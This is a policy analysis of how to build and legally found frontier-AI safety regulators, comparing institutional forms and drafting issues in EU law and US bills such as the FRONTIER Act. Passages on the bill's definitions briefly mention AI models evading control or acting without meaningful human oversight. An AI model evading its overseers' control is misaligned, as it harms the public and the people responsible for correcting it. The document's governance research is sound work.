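A frontier-AI division could use its host's lawyers, investigators and computer systems from the first day, but the host may put its other work first. A communications regulator that receives thousands of complaints about children's accounts may treat a handful of AI developers as a low priority, especially in a year without incidents. The act should therefore name the committee or official who decides frontier-AI cases. Otherwise, the head of the division is one manager among many, and the host's board can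 take over any case it finds awkward.

### An office-holder with another body's staff

Australia's eSafety Commissioner regulates harmful material online. Parliament created the office in 2015 to protect children and later extended its remit to adults. The Online Safety Act 2021 gives the office's powers to one person, the Commissioner. These include ordering platforms to remove material and demanding information from them. The Act requires the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) to supply the Commissioner's staff, so they are ACMA employees. The office's funding appears as a programme in ACMA's budget.

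Australia's eSafety Commissioner signs decisions and goes to court under the title of the office. In 2023 the Commissioner fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 for failing to properly answer questions about how it dealt with child abuse material. The members of the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) had no part in that decision. X took the Commissioner to the Federal Court and lost in October 2024. Abolishing the office would take an act of Parliament.

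This form lets a legislature create an independent decision-maker without first setting up a payroll and an office. It also gives journalists and legislators one person to question. But the Commissioner has to negotiate for staff with an organisation that has its own priorities, and a single office-holder can struggle with a growing workload. Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition regulator, reviewed the Act for the government and recommended a commission with several members. The government published her report in February 2025.

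Australia could use the same form for its frontier-AI regulator. A commissioner could have the power to penalise developers and could borrow testers from the AI Safety Institute, so the country would not have to recruit twice from a small pool. However, the testers would remain employees of the industry department, which would control their pay and promotion while the government is trying to attract AI companies.

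### A separate statutory body

The Office for Nuclear Regulation left the Health and Safety Executive in April 2014. The Energy Act 2013 gives it legal personality. It employs its own inspectors, signs site licences and defends those licences in court. Parliament would have to pass another act to abolish it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar position, although American law attaches less importance to legal personality. Its commissioners, five when there are no vacancies, decide by majority vote, and the agency hires its own staff. An opponent who challenges a licence in a federal appeals court names the Commission and the United States as respondents. Texas's challenge to the licence for a private storage site for spent nuclear fuel reached the Supreme Court as *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, decided in 2025. The 1974 act established the Commission, so only Congress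 can abolish it.

A separate body does not always make the final decision. The European Medicines Agency and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both have legal personality. When a new medicine needs EU-wide approval, the medicines agency's scientific committee assesses the evidence and gives an opinion, but the Commission grants or refuses the authorisation. A company whose application fails therefore sues the Commission. EASA, by contrast, issues certificates for aircraft designs in its own name. A manufacturer can appeal to a board inside the agency and then to the EU's General Court. But EASA cannot fine a manufacturer that later breaks the rules and has to ask the Commission to do so. EU legislation created both agencies, and dissolving either would require further EU legislation.

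Legal personality lets a safety body hold a lease in its own name, but if the minister still makes every decision, the body can only advise. The founding act has to state who exercises each power.

Separate bodies also take a long time to build. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) reports that the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will supervise 40 financial groups directly, came into existence on 26 June 2024 and should be fully operational about four years later. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argued that a new institution might be quicker and cheaper than reshaping an old one, but AMLA's timetable casts doubt on the claim about speed. Stix also warned that institutions are hard to change once they exist and that nobody can forecast which kind of AI governance will be needed. These are reasons to settle the form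 early but leave room to adjust the functions.

### What EU law lets an agency decide

In the EU, the courts limit how much authority legislators can give an agency. The limits come from a dispute about scrap metal.

In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, ran a scheme to keep the price of scrap even. Steelmakers paid a levy that subsidised imports. The High Authority left the daily work to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, objected to the sum it was charged, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour in June 1958. The reasoning, now called the Meroni doctrine, has three steps.

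1. An institution cannot give away more power than it has. If it must give reasons for its decisions and answer for them in court, the body that acts for it must do the same.
2. It may delegate clearly defined executive powers, because a court can compare their use with objective criteria.
3. It may not delegate a discretion so wide that the other body ends up making policy. That would be an "actual transfer of responsibility" and would upset the balance that the treaty sets between the institutions.

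For decades, lawyers read this as a reason to let agencies advise and the Commission decide. Then in 2012 the EU gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the power to restrict short selling. A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, which in a panic can drive a bank's share price down further. Britain, then still a member state, asked the Court of Justice to annul the power. It argued that ESMA would have to judge what threatened financial stability, and that *Meroni* prohibited this kind of discretion. It also argued that the treaties provide for giving such powers to the Commission, or sometimes the Council, but not to agencies.

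The court rejected the challenge in January 2014. It noted that the bodies in *Meroni* were private, whereas the EU legislature had created ESMA. ESMA could intervene only if a threat to the markets or to financial stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately. It had to weigh specified factors, such as whether the measure would significantly reduce the threat, and consult the body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. Any restriction was temporary, and ESMA had to review it at least every three months. The court concluded that these conditions made the power precise enough for judges to review. It also held that the treaty provisions on the Commission did not stop the legislature from giving such a power to a specialised agency.

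Under *Meroni*, a politically accountable institution must still take responsibility for decisions that involve real policy choices, so Bruegel goes somewhat too far in concluding that the doctrine has in effect been superseded. The Court of Justice relied on it again in June 2024, in a case about Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency had drawn up the plan for winding up the bank. The court held that the plan became binding only when the Commission endorsed it, so its opponents should have sued the Commission rather than the agency.

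No court has applied these rulings to an AI agency. Bruegel sorts the Commission's digital powers into technical ones, such as inspections and audits, and discretionary ones, such as choosing which companies the rules cover. A drafter who applies the same distinction to frontier AI would sort the powers roughly as follows.

| Decision | Could an independent EU agency take it? |
|---|---|
| Demand documents, inspect a developer, test a model | Yes |
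| Find that a provider missed a defined duty, such as reporting an incident | Yes |
| Impose a fine | Yes, if the law fixes the criteria and the maximum |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Probably, under conditions like those on ESMA's short-selling power |
| Judge whether a developer has reduced a systemic risk enough | Doubtful, unless the Commission first sets measurable criteria |
| Add a model to the strictest category by case-by-case judgement | Safer with the Commission |
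| Write general rules | No; the agency could draft them for the Commission to adopt |

The uncertain cases depend on how the law is drafted. Suppose an agency finds that a model can break into hospital networks. If the law allows it to withdraw any model that is "too dangerous", the agency has to decide how much danger society should accept. The law could instead allow withdrawal only if the Commission has listed this capability in advance, two separate teams have confirmed it and the developer has missed a deadline to fix it, with the order expiring after three months. A judge can check each of these conditions. Drafting also affects how much discretion is needed to decide which models the rules cover. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. Checking that number takes much less discretion than adding a model below the threshold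 because of its capabilities.

During the omnibus negotiations, a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, gave the AI Office more discretion. It only allowed the Office to launch an investigation, whereas an earlier version had obliged it to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The draft was not the final law. A duty with a clear trigger would be easier to transfer to an agency later than a discretionary power.

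### The dispute over a European agency

The European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and 2019, as Stix records. The idea came up again once the Commission was enforcing three large digital laws: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Digital Markets Act on the largest technology companies. Ministers from 13 member states discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025.

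The most detailed current plan comes from the analyst Maria Koomen and Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament but writes in a personal capacity. Their Digital Enforcement Agency would take over enforcement of all three laws. They would start with a forum in which existing regulators coordinate, then convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which runs spending programmes, into the new agency during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. The converted agency would keep its offices, personnel procedures and accounting, but its programmes would move elsewhere. An executive agency cannot impose fines, so the EU would have to amend each digital law and pass a founding act under its treaty power to harmonise the single market.

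The Commission would still make policy and decide which companies and models the strictest rules cover. The agency would investigate, inspect and impose fines, and its executive board, made up of a chair and five other full-time members, would make the final decisions. A Commission representative would attend board meetings without a vote. Under the plan, the agency would have 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's existing enforcement teams. One of its four departments would cover general-purpose models and data processing, with about 140 staff for 10 to 14 companies.

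CERRE, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European Digital Agency that could also absorb these powers. Zenner and Koomen note that CERRE's members include companies that such an agency would supervise. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) criticises present institutions because they do not always coordinate well when policy goals conflict.

Zenner and Koomen report that Commission officials defend the current arrangement by citing the benefits of keeping policy and enforcement in one institution. The 2024 decision follows the same logic, requiring the AI Office to coordinate AI Act enforcement fully with the Commission's enforcement of the platform and market laws. Zenner and Koomen reply that the teams have nevertheless struggled to work together on shared problems such as deepfakes. If so, sharing an institution was not enough to ensure coordination, although separating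 the teams could still make it worse. Brussels and national governments have also been reluctant to give up regulatory powers, and governments do not want to pay for another EU body, according to *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Supporters of an agency argue mainly that the Commission is exposed to political pressure. It negotiates trade with the United States while enforcing rules against American companies, and Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) questions whether a political body can also be a credible watchdog. The platform law requires "complete independence" of the national authorities that enforce it but sets no similar requirement for the Commission (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

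Even so, Bruegel advised in March 2026 against moving AI Act enforcement for now and recommended an agency for the platform law only. The paper found no evidence so far that the Commission had enforced any of the three laws incorrectly, though it noted that a failure to act is hard to prove. Its main objection was that the AI rules were still changing. Legislators had added the provisions on general-purpose models in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission proposed amendments before the Act fully applied. If the enforcement staff moved to an agency, the people writing the next amendments could no longer draw on their expertise. Zenner and Koomen answer that the relevant parts of the Act will have applied for two years by the time the agency they propose starts.

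Bruegel's argument is stronger for now, partly because of *Meroni*. An agency needs precise criteria before it can lawfully take decisions with serious consequences, and nobody can yet write them for most dangerous capabilities. A frontier-AI agency founded today would therefore have to send its hardest cases back to the Commission. This could change as testing methods mature. Zenner and Koomen point out that the AI Act requires the Commission to review the Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and, a year later, to consider whether enforcement needs a separate EU agency.

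### Bodies named in AI statutes

South Korea, Spain and Ireland each deal with an AI body in legislation or in a published plan for legislation, but the legal effects differ greatly.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, includes an article on an AI safety institute. As promulgated in January 2025, the article allows the science minister to operate such an institute but does not require it. The government had already opened the institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The minister holds the power to investigate companies and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. The article makes the institute more visible and gives it a clear purpose, but closing it would not clearly break the law.

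Spain chose a separate body, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). Parliament authorised it in the budget law for 2022, and the government approved its statute by royal decree in August 2023. AESIA has legal personality and its own assets, which make it formally more separate from its ministry than Britain's medicines regulator is. But its president, who also chairs its governing council, is a serving politician, the secretary of state responsible for digitalisation and AI. A draft law that the Spanish cabinet approved in March 2025 would make AESIA one of several authorities enforcing the AI Act.

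In February 2026 the Irish government published the general scheme of an AI bill, an outline that comes before the full legal text. The bill would create the AI Office of Ireland, a statutory body to coordinate the country's regulators and act as the contact point for the EU. Existing regulators would continue to enforce the rules in their own sectors.

AESIA and the Irish office mainly deal with AI systems in use, for example in recruitment. They are not designed to supervise frontier developers, because the AI Act reserves supervision of general-purpose models for the Commission. A country outside the EU that copied either statute would therefore have to add powers over models.

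### How the forms compare

The EU AI Office was the fastest case, existing in law four weeks after the Commission's decision. Spain needed about two and a half years from the budget law to the first meeting of AESIA's governing council, and AMLA, the slowest case, will need about four years. A government that wants to start testing models this year will almost certainly begin with a unit. If it also wants to fine developers or stop a model, the legislature should at least define those powers and name who exercises them, even if the staff stay in the ministry. The ratings for autonomy, coordination and visibility are judgements drawn from the cases, and a well-drafted act can raise or lower a body's rating by one step.

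| Form | Autonomy | Coordination | Visibility | Speed of creation | Ease of abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry | Low; the minister can redirect it | Strong within the ministry | Varies with the ministry's attention | Weeks or months | Very easy; an internal decision |
| Executive agency | Low in law, often higher in practice | Strong with the ministry | Good; own name, chief executive and accounts | Months | Easy; a ministerial decision |
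| Protected division of a regulator | Medium; the law protects decisions, but the host controls resources | Strong with the host's other work | Medium; can disappear behind the host | Quick once the act passes | Hard; a change in the law |
| Office-holder with another body's staff | High over decisions, low over staff | Good with the supporting body | High; one person answers | Quick once the act passes | Hard; a change in the law |
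| Separate statutory body | Highest, if it signs its own decisions | Weak unless the law requires cooperation | High; own budget and reports | Two to four years | Hardest; a change in the law, and staff and contracts to transfer |

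## Writing the founding provisions

A safety body can use only the powers its founding clauses give it, and gaps in those clauses tend to go unnoticed until a developer refuses a request. The most instructive text so far is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its 74 pages regulate frontier developers in detail but only partly set up the regulator.

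Four other US texts cover some of the same ground:

- the AI Security and Innovation Act, the House Science Committee's bill to put CAISI into law;
- the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would set federal safety requirements for frontier models;
- the MONITOR Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff that would require approval before a release;
- the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024 and which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

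The 2024 bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse in the same way. Democrats will then control both houses, as Lau and colleagues report, and will decide which proposals come back.

### Establishment and the head of the body

An establishment clause gives the body its statutory basis and its place in the government. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause. It gives most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but a single line in the definitions creates that post and provides only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the holder. No section sets up an office or provides staff, and the only income is a fee that covers the cost of registering developers. The bill does not mention CAISI, which already employs people who test models.

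Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to

- issue regulations on the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks;
- issue regulations on licensing and overseeing private assessors;
- issue criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger new duties;
- set up a confidential channel through which developers and the public can report critical safety incidents;
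- set up a channel for large developers' reports on catastrophic risk, including risk from models that they use only internally.

The deadline runs from enactment, even if no one has been appointed Under Secretary. Each regulation must also go through the ordinary US procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and considers them before issuing the final rule. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would start without an office and have until 30 June to complete three sets of regulations.

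Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment even if nobody staffed the office. But the largest developers would not have to hire a private assessor until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor with room for the work. Without staff to issue a licence, the most demanding part of the act would never take effect. Developers would also have to report incidents within 72 hours through a channel that might not exist yet. Meanwhile, the July text would have immediately barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in the same areas.

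It is unclear whether Trahan's November revision, which leaves stricter state laws in place, also fixes the provisions for the office. She published a section-by-section summary on 19 November, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and a summary has no power to create an office. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill, SAFE and MONITOR as each setting up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but a bill that provided for an Under Secretary in a single line would also fit that description. To fix the provisions, the revised bill would need a section establishing the office, a power to hire and authority to spend money.

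The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish a different institution. Obernolte and Trahan's original combined draft had CAISI develop voluntary guidelines and evaluate AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They then divided the draft among committees by subject, and the safety rules went to Energy and Commerce. If Congress passed both bills, the Commerce Department would have a centre with testers and an Under Secretary with powers, but nothing in the July FRONTIER text would connect them.

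The founding provisions should state who appoints the head of the body, how long the term lasts, and who acts during a vacancy. Without a rule for vacancies, a developer can argue that nobody had the authority to sign a decision while the post was empty. The 2024 bill followed the practice for the Commerce Department's other under secretaries, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Secretary make the appointment alone.

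The US Constitution allows this for officials whom a Senate-confirmed superior directs. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that the health secretary could appoint the members of an expert panel because he could remove them at will and review their recommendations before they took effect. The FRONTIER appointment would probably be upheld for the same reason, but only if the Under Secretary is a subordinate. The bill does not state whether the Secretary may review the Under Secretary's rules, so a company that disliked a rule would have a reason to raise the question in court.

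### Objectives and functions

An objectives clause shows staff, ministers and judges what the body's powers are for. Without one, a new minister can lawfully redirect the body, as British ministers did when they removed bias from their AI institute's remit.

The FRONTIER Act sets no objective for the Under Secretary. The nearest equivalent is a test used throughout the bill, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this test if its safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. For example, a model might have expected benefits of $20 billion and a one-in-ten chance of causing a $50 billion accident. The expected loss is $5 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes, although many people would refuse those odds. A drafter who wants a stricter rule has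 to write it into the objective, for example by setting a level of risk that no benefit can justify.

Definitions can narrow an objective too. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the sponsors' June draft did not require a single incident. That requirement would exclude a model that stole $2 billion through thousands of unconnected small thefts.

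The functions clause lists the body's jobs and makes each one either a duty or an option. The Under Secretary *must* review every report from a developer but *may* review reports from the public. If the office is short of staff, the public's reports will wait. If the list omits a function, a court may hold that the body has no authority to perform it or spend money on it.

### Access to information and models

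A safety body needs a legal right to demand documents, question staff and test models. The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a provider and evaluate its model through a remote connection or with the source code, but Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to do either.

The Under Secretary would be closer to the British position than the bill's length suggests. Developers would have to submit their incident reports and unredacted copies of documents they publish with redactions. The Under Secretary could also ask for the working papers of the private assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, and order an extra assessment, for example after an incident. The assessors would have access to the models, but no clause gives the government that access.

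1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan of the tests and methods it will use. The Under Secretary grants the licence on finding that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. A very large developer hires a licensed organisation and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the organisation reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing weaknesses and recommended corrections.
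4. The developer has 14 days to describe its response to the organisation, which has seven days to judge whether the response is enough. The Under Secretary receives a summary and that judgement within 30 days of the original report.
5. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Supporters argue that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. On Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, called for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill provides that accountability mainly through the licence, which a verifier can lose if the models it has verified turn out to be unsafe. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue the verifier, because they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death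 or serious physical injury.

It is also doubtful that there is a market to compete in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry that has yet to be built. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have had doubts too, since the bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report annually on whether enough assessors exist and how independent they are. California has also chosen private assessors, and its law SB 813 sets up the framework for them. In November 2026 the governor's expert group recommended making independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

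The SAFE draft would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. Its sponsors were still asking for comments when they published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). For a country with a handful of developers, SAFE's approach is the better starting point. Public testers can hire private specialists for particular tasks, but a government that relies on private assessors and has never had access to a model will find it hard to check their work.

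| Text | Who tests models | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private assessors with a government licence | Commerce Secretary, against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private assessors | The government |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Private assessors | The government, by withholding approval |

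Hashim and colleagues describe three current proposals, but name the Commerce Secretary as holding the blocking power only for SAFE. Neither the AI Security and Innovation Act nor the 2024 bill fits neatly into the table. The former, the Science Committee's bill, is about CAISI itself, and the compulsory rules for developers went into FRONTIER. The office proposed in the 2024 bill would have reviewed frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before their first deployment.

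A release gate like MONITOR's also needs a clause for delays, because without one the first late review will end up in court. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a gate is only as effective as its agency's capacity allows. If a review runs late, the law can either block the model's release, which penalises the developer for the government's staff shortage, or allow it, as the American AI Security Act would. One solution is to allow the body a single extension and require it to explain the delay in writing.

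### Rules, corrections and halts

A body needs rule-making power to turn broad duties into precise ones and revise them as models change; otherwise it can only issue guidance, which developers may ignore. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write rules on what a safety framework must address and review those rules every year. Each developer would still choose its own risk thresholds but would have to keep to them. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised version contains no binding federal safety standards either.

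SAFE goes much further. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved, which would in effect let it prohibit fully automated AI research. A power this broad needs criteria in the act itself, or the first company to face it will argue that the legislature delegated a decision it should have made.

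A regulator needs a power that falls between writing rules and stopping a model, which is the power to order a specific repair. The July FRONTIER text does not provide it. An assessor may recommend corrections, and the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about them, but no clause requires the developer to carry them out, and the Under Secretary cannot order it to. The drafters foresaw that a developer might not act, because an assessor keeps its licence if it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them. If a company declines to fix a serious weakness that does not yet threaten imminent catastrophe, the government can only publish its concern or wait.

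When a risk becomes imminent, the Commerce Secretary takes over. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement, so the Under Secretary, who has the specialist role, can neither stop a model nor prevent the Secretary from stopping one. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so the conflict between promotion and safety affects the most important decision in the act.

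The emergency procedure begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgement and, if time is too short, without warning the developer. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, which can be renewed with fresh findings. If both sides use all their time, the hearing ends on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue the final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, he or she could issue another provisional order only on materially different facts.

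Two details of the emergency clause are worth copying. An order also covers modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer cannot avoid it by retraining and renaming the model. Each order must also state the conditions for ending it, so the developer knows what it has to do.

The provision on evidence needs more careful drafting. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department has already published relevant methods. A department that publishes no methods can skip the assessment, so the clause discourages the scientific work it depends on. If the department has published methods, the Secretary would have to apply them to a model that the government has no right to test.

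The same section makes the Secretary's procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised orders, but it leaves no alternative if the Secretary fails to act. It would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the same day that would let the Department of Homeland Security order slowdowns and shutdowns. Hashim (2026) raises a similar worry about another draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, arguing that a leaked proposal Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. A drafter who wants an exclusive procedure should at least name a second official who can use it.

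### Penalties and appeals

Without a penalty clause, the duties in the act are in effect voluntary. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for most violations and counts each day as a new violation, so a company that withheld access from its assessor for a year could owe $365 million. Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

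The Under Secretary could not impose any of these penalties. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted into the scheme, would have to sue. An office that found a violation would have to persuade the Justice Department to assign lawyers to the case. If the department declined, a participating state attorney general could sue in most cases, but only the federal Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

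An appeals clause sets which court hears a challenge, how quickly, and whether the order stays in force in the meantime. Without one, general administrative law applies, and a company could look for a sympathetic court and ask it to suspend the order for months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would first go to a hearing that the Secretary controls, and no court could review it at that stage except on constitutional grounds. Challenges to a final order would go to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the judge decided otherwise, and the judge could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. This process is quick, but a company could lose up to 45 days of business before any independent judge looked at the facts. Review by a judge within the first two weeks would be fairer and add little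 delay.

### Defining scope so that it can be updated

Scope clauses set which models and companies the act covers. Training computation, measured in elementary mathematical operations, roughly indicates how capable a model might be. Spending and revenue indicate which companies can afford demanding duties. The FRONTIER Act combines all three in tiers, totalling revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

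| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed assessor |

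The June draft defined a large developer by annual revenue of $500 million, which would have captured OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The July tiers are better matched to risk because they also count spending, but a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spends $20 billion on an extremely capable model and sells nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier and need no safety framework. Requiring a developer to meet either test, rather than both, would bring it in. Revenue tests also depend on how the act treats corporate groups. The bill counts affiliates' revenue, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only companies linked through an intermediary. Read literally, it might leave out a parent company that owns its laboratory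 directly.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a scope clause can miss the event that prompted it. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast points out that it applies only to systems offered to outside customers and to incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

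Any numerical threshold in a statute will go out of date. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, and requires a review at least every two years. If engineers found a way to train the same model with half the computation, a system that used to take 1.6 × 10^26 operations would take 0.8 × 10^26, and the bill would no longer cover it although it would be just as dangerous. The bill also instructs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that capture every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, which in this case would require lowering them.

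An unrestricted power to raise thresholds carries a political risk as well. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to deregulate the industry could appoint an Under Secretary willing to raise the $5 billion threshold to $500 billion. A judge could review that decision against the criteria in the act, but only if somebody brought a case. Developers who benefit from the change would not sue, and US courts dismiss cases brought by people who cannot show that the decision injured them personally.

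The remedy is to make it easy to widen the scope and hard to narrow it. The body could lower a threshold by ordinary regulation, after consultation and with published reasons. It could also bring a single model into scope if tests show that it has a dangerous capability listed in the act. Raising a threshold would require the body's written technical advice and a vote of the legislature. In Britain, both Houses of Parliament could vote to approve the regulation. Congress cannot give itself a simple veto over regulations, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that it must legislate in the normal way. A US act would instead have to provide that no increase takes effect until Congress passes, and the president signs, a joint resolution approving it. Sums of money could rise automatically with inflation, so that nobody needs the power to raise them for that reason.

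Under these safeguards, the body may be kept busy with ordinary models for years if the legislature is slow to approve an increase. To limit this, the act could let the body exempt a class of models for 12 months once it has published test results that show low risk. A second exemption would need the legislature's agreement.

### An illustrative set of clauses

The following clauses are a plain-language illustration for a country that gives one body both evaluation and supervision. A real act would need definitions, cross-references and the country's own constitutional forms.

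1. This act establishes the Frontier AI Safety Authority. The minister must provide it with staff and premises, and its deadlines run from the day its first head takes office.
2. The Authority's objective is to protect the public from severe harm caused by frontier AI. It has no duty to promote the AI industry.
3. The Authority must test frontier models, supervise their developers, write safety rules and review every incident report from a developer. It may advise other public bodies.
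4. The act names who appoints the head and for how long. A deputy holds all the head's powers whenever the post is empty.
5. The Authority may demand documents, question staff and test any frontier model, released or unreleased. It may appoint private specialists to help, but they report to the Authority.
6. The Authority may make binding safety rules after public consultation. If it misses a deadline for a rule, the minimum standards in the schedule to this act apply until it makes one.
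7. If a developer breaks a rule or leaves a serious weakness in place, the Authority may order it to make a specific correction by a fixed date.
8. If a model presents an imminent risk of severe harm, the head may halt its training, use or release for up to 45 days, and may extend the halt by 90 days at a time on fresh evidence. The order must state what would end it, and it also covers modified copies.
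9. The Authority may fine a developer that breaks this act, up to a percentage of its worldwide turnover. Breaking a halt order is a crime.
10. A developer may appeal to a named court, which must hear a challenge to a halt within 14 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.
11. The act covers any developer that passes the computation threshold and either the spending or the revenue threshold. The Authority may lower a threshold by regulation, or add a single model on the evidence of tests. Only the legislature may approve an increase beyond inflation.

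## Protecting decisions from political and industry pressure

An order that halts a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so the developer will probably complain to ministers as well as to a court. If a minister can dismiss the head of the safety body at any time, a hint from the minister may be enough to get the order withdrawn. Founding acts therefore often contain clauses that protect decision-makers. These clauses make up a body's formal independence, which can differ from how freely it acts in practice. Each clause also takes some control away from politicians whom voters can remove.

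| Protection | Pressure it resists | Cost in democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Minister and legislature both approve the head | A minister installs an ally | Either side can leave the post empty |
| One long fixed term, with no renewal | The head does favours in the hope of reappointment | A new government inherits someone it did not choose |
| Removal only on listed grounds | Dismissal over an unwelcome decision | Voters cannot easily get rid of a poor head |
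| No ministerial directions on single cases | A minister intervenes for one company | Ministers face questions about decisions they could not change |
| Duty to publish directions | Secret instructions | Small; ministers lose some confidentiality |
| Rules on shareholdings and later jobs | Leniency towards a past or future employer | Elected leaders have fewer candidates to choose from |
| A board instead of a single head | Pressure on one person | The public finds it harder to see who is responsible |

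### Appointment, term and removal

The rules on appointment, term and removal only work together. A seven-year term gives little protection if the minister can end it at any time, and strict removal rules make a bad appointment hard to undo. An act can make bad appointments easier to undo by allowing removal for persistent failure to perform listed duties, such as reviewing incident reports, once a judge or an independent panel has confirmed the facts. Disagreement with a decision should not be grounds for removal.

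A government can also avoid a removal clause by abolishing the post. In 2008, Hungary appointed a data-protection commissioner for a six-year term. It replaced his office with a new authority at the end of 2011, ending his term almost three years early. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had breached EU law, which required data-protection authorities to be completely independent. A founding act can close this gap by providing that the serving head moves to any successor body for the rest of the term.

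### Directions from ministers

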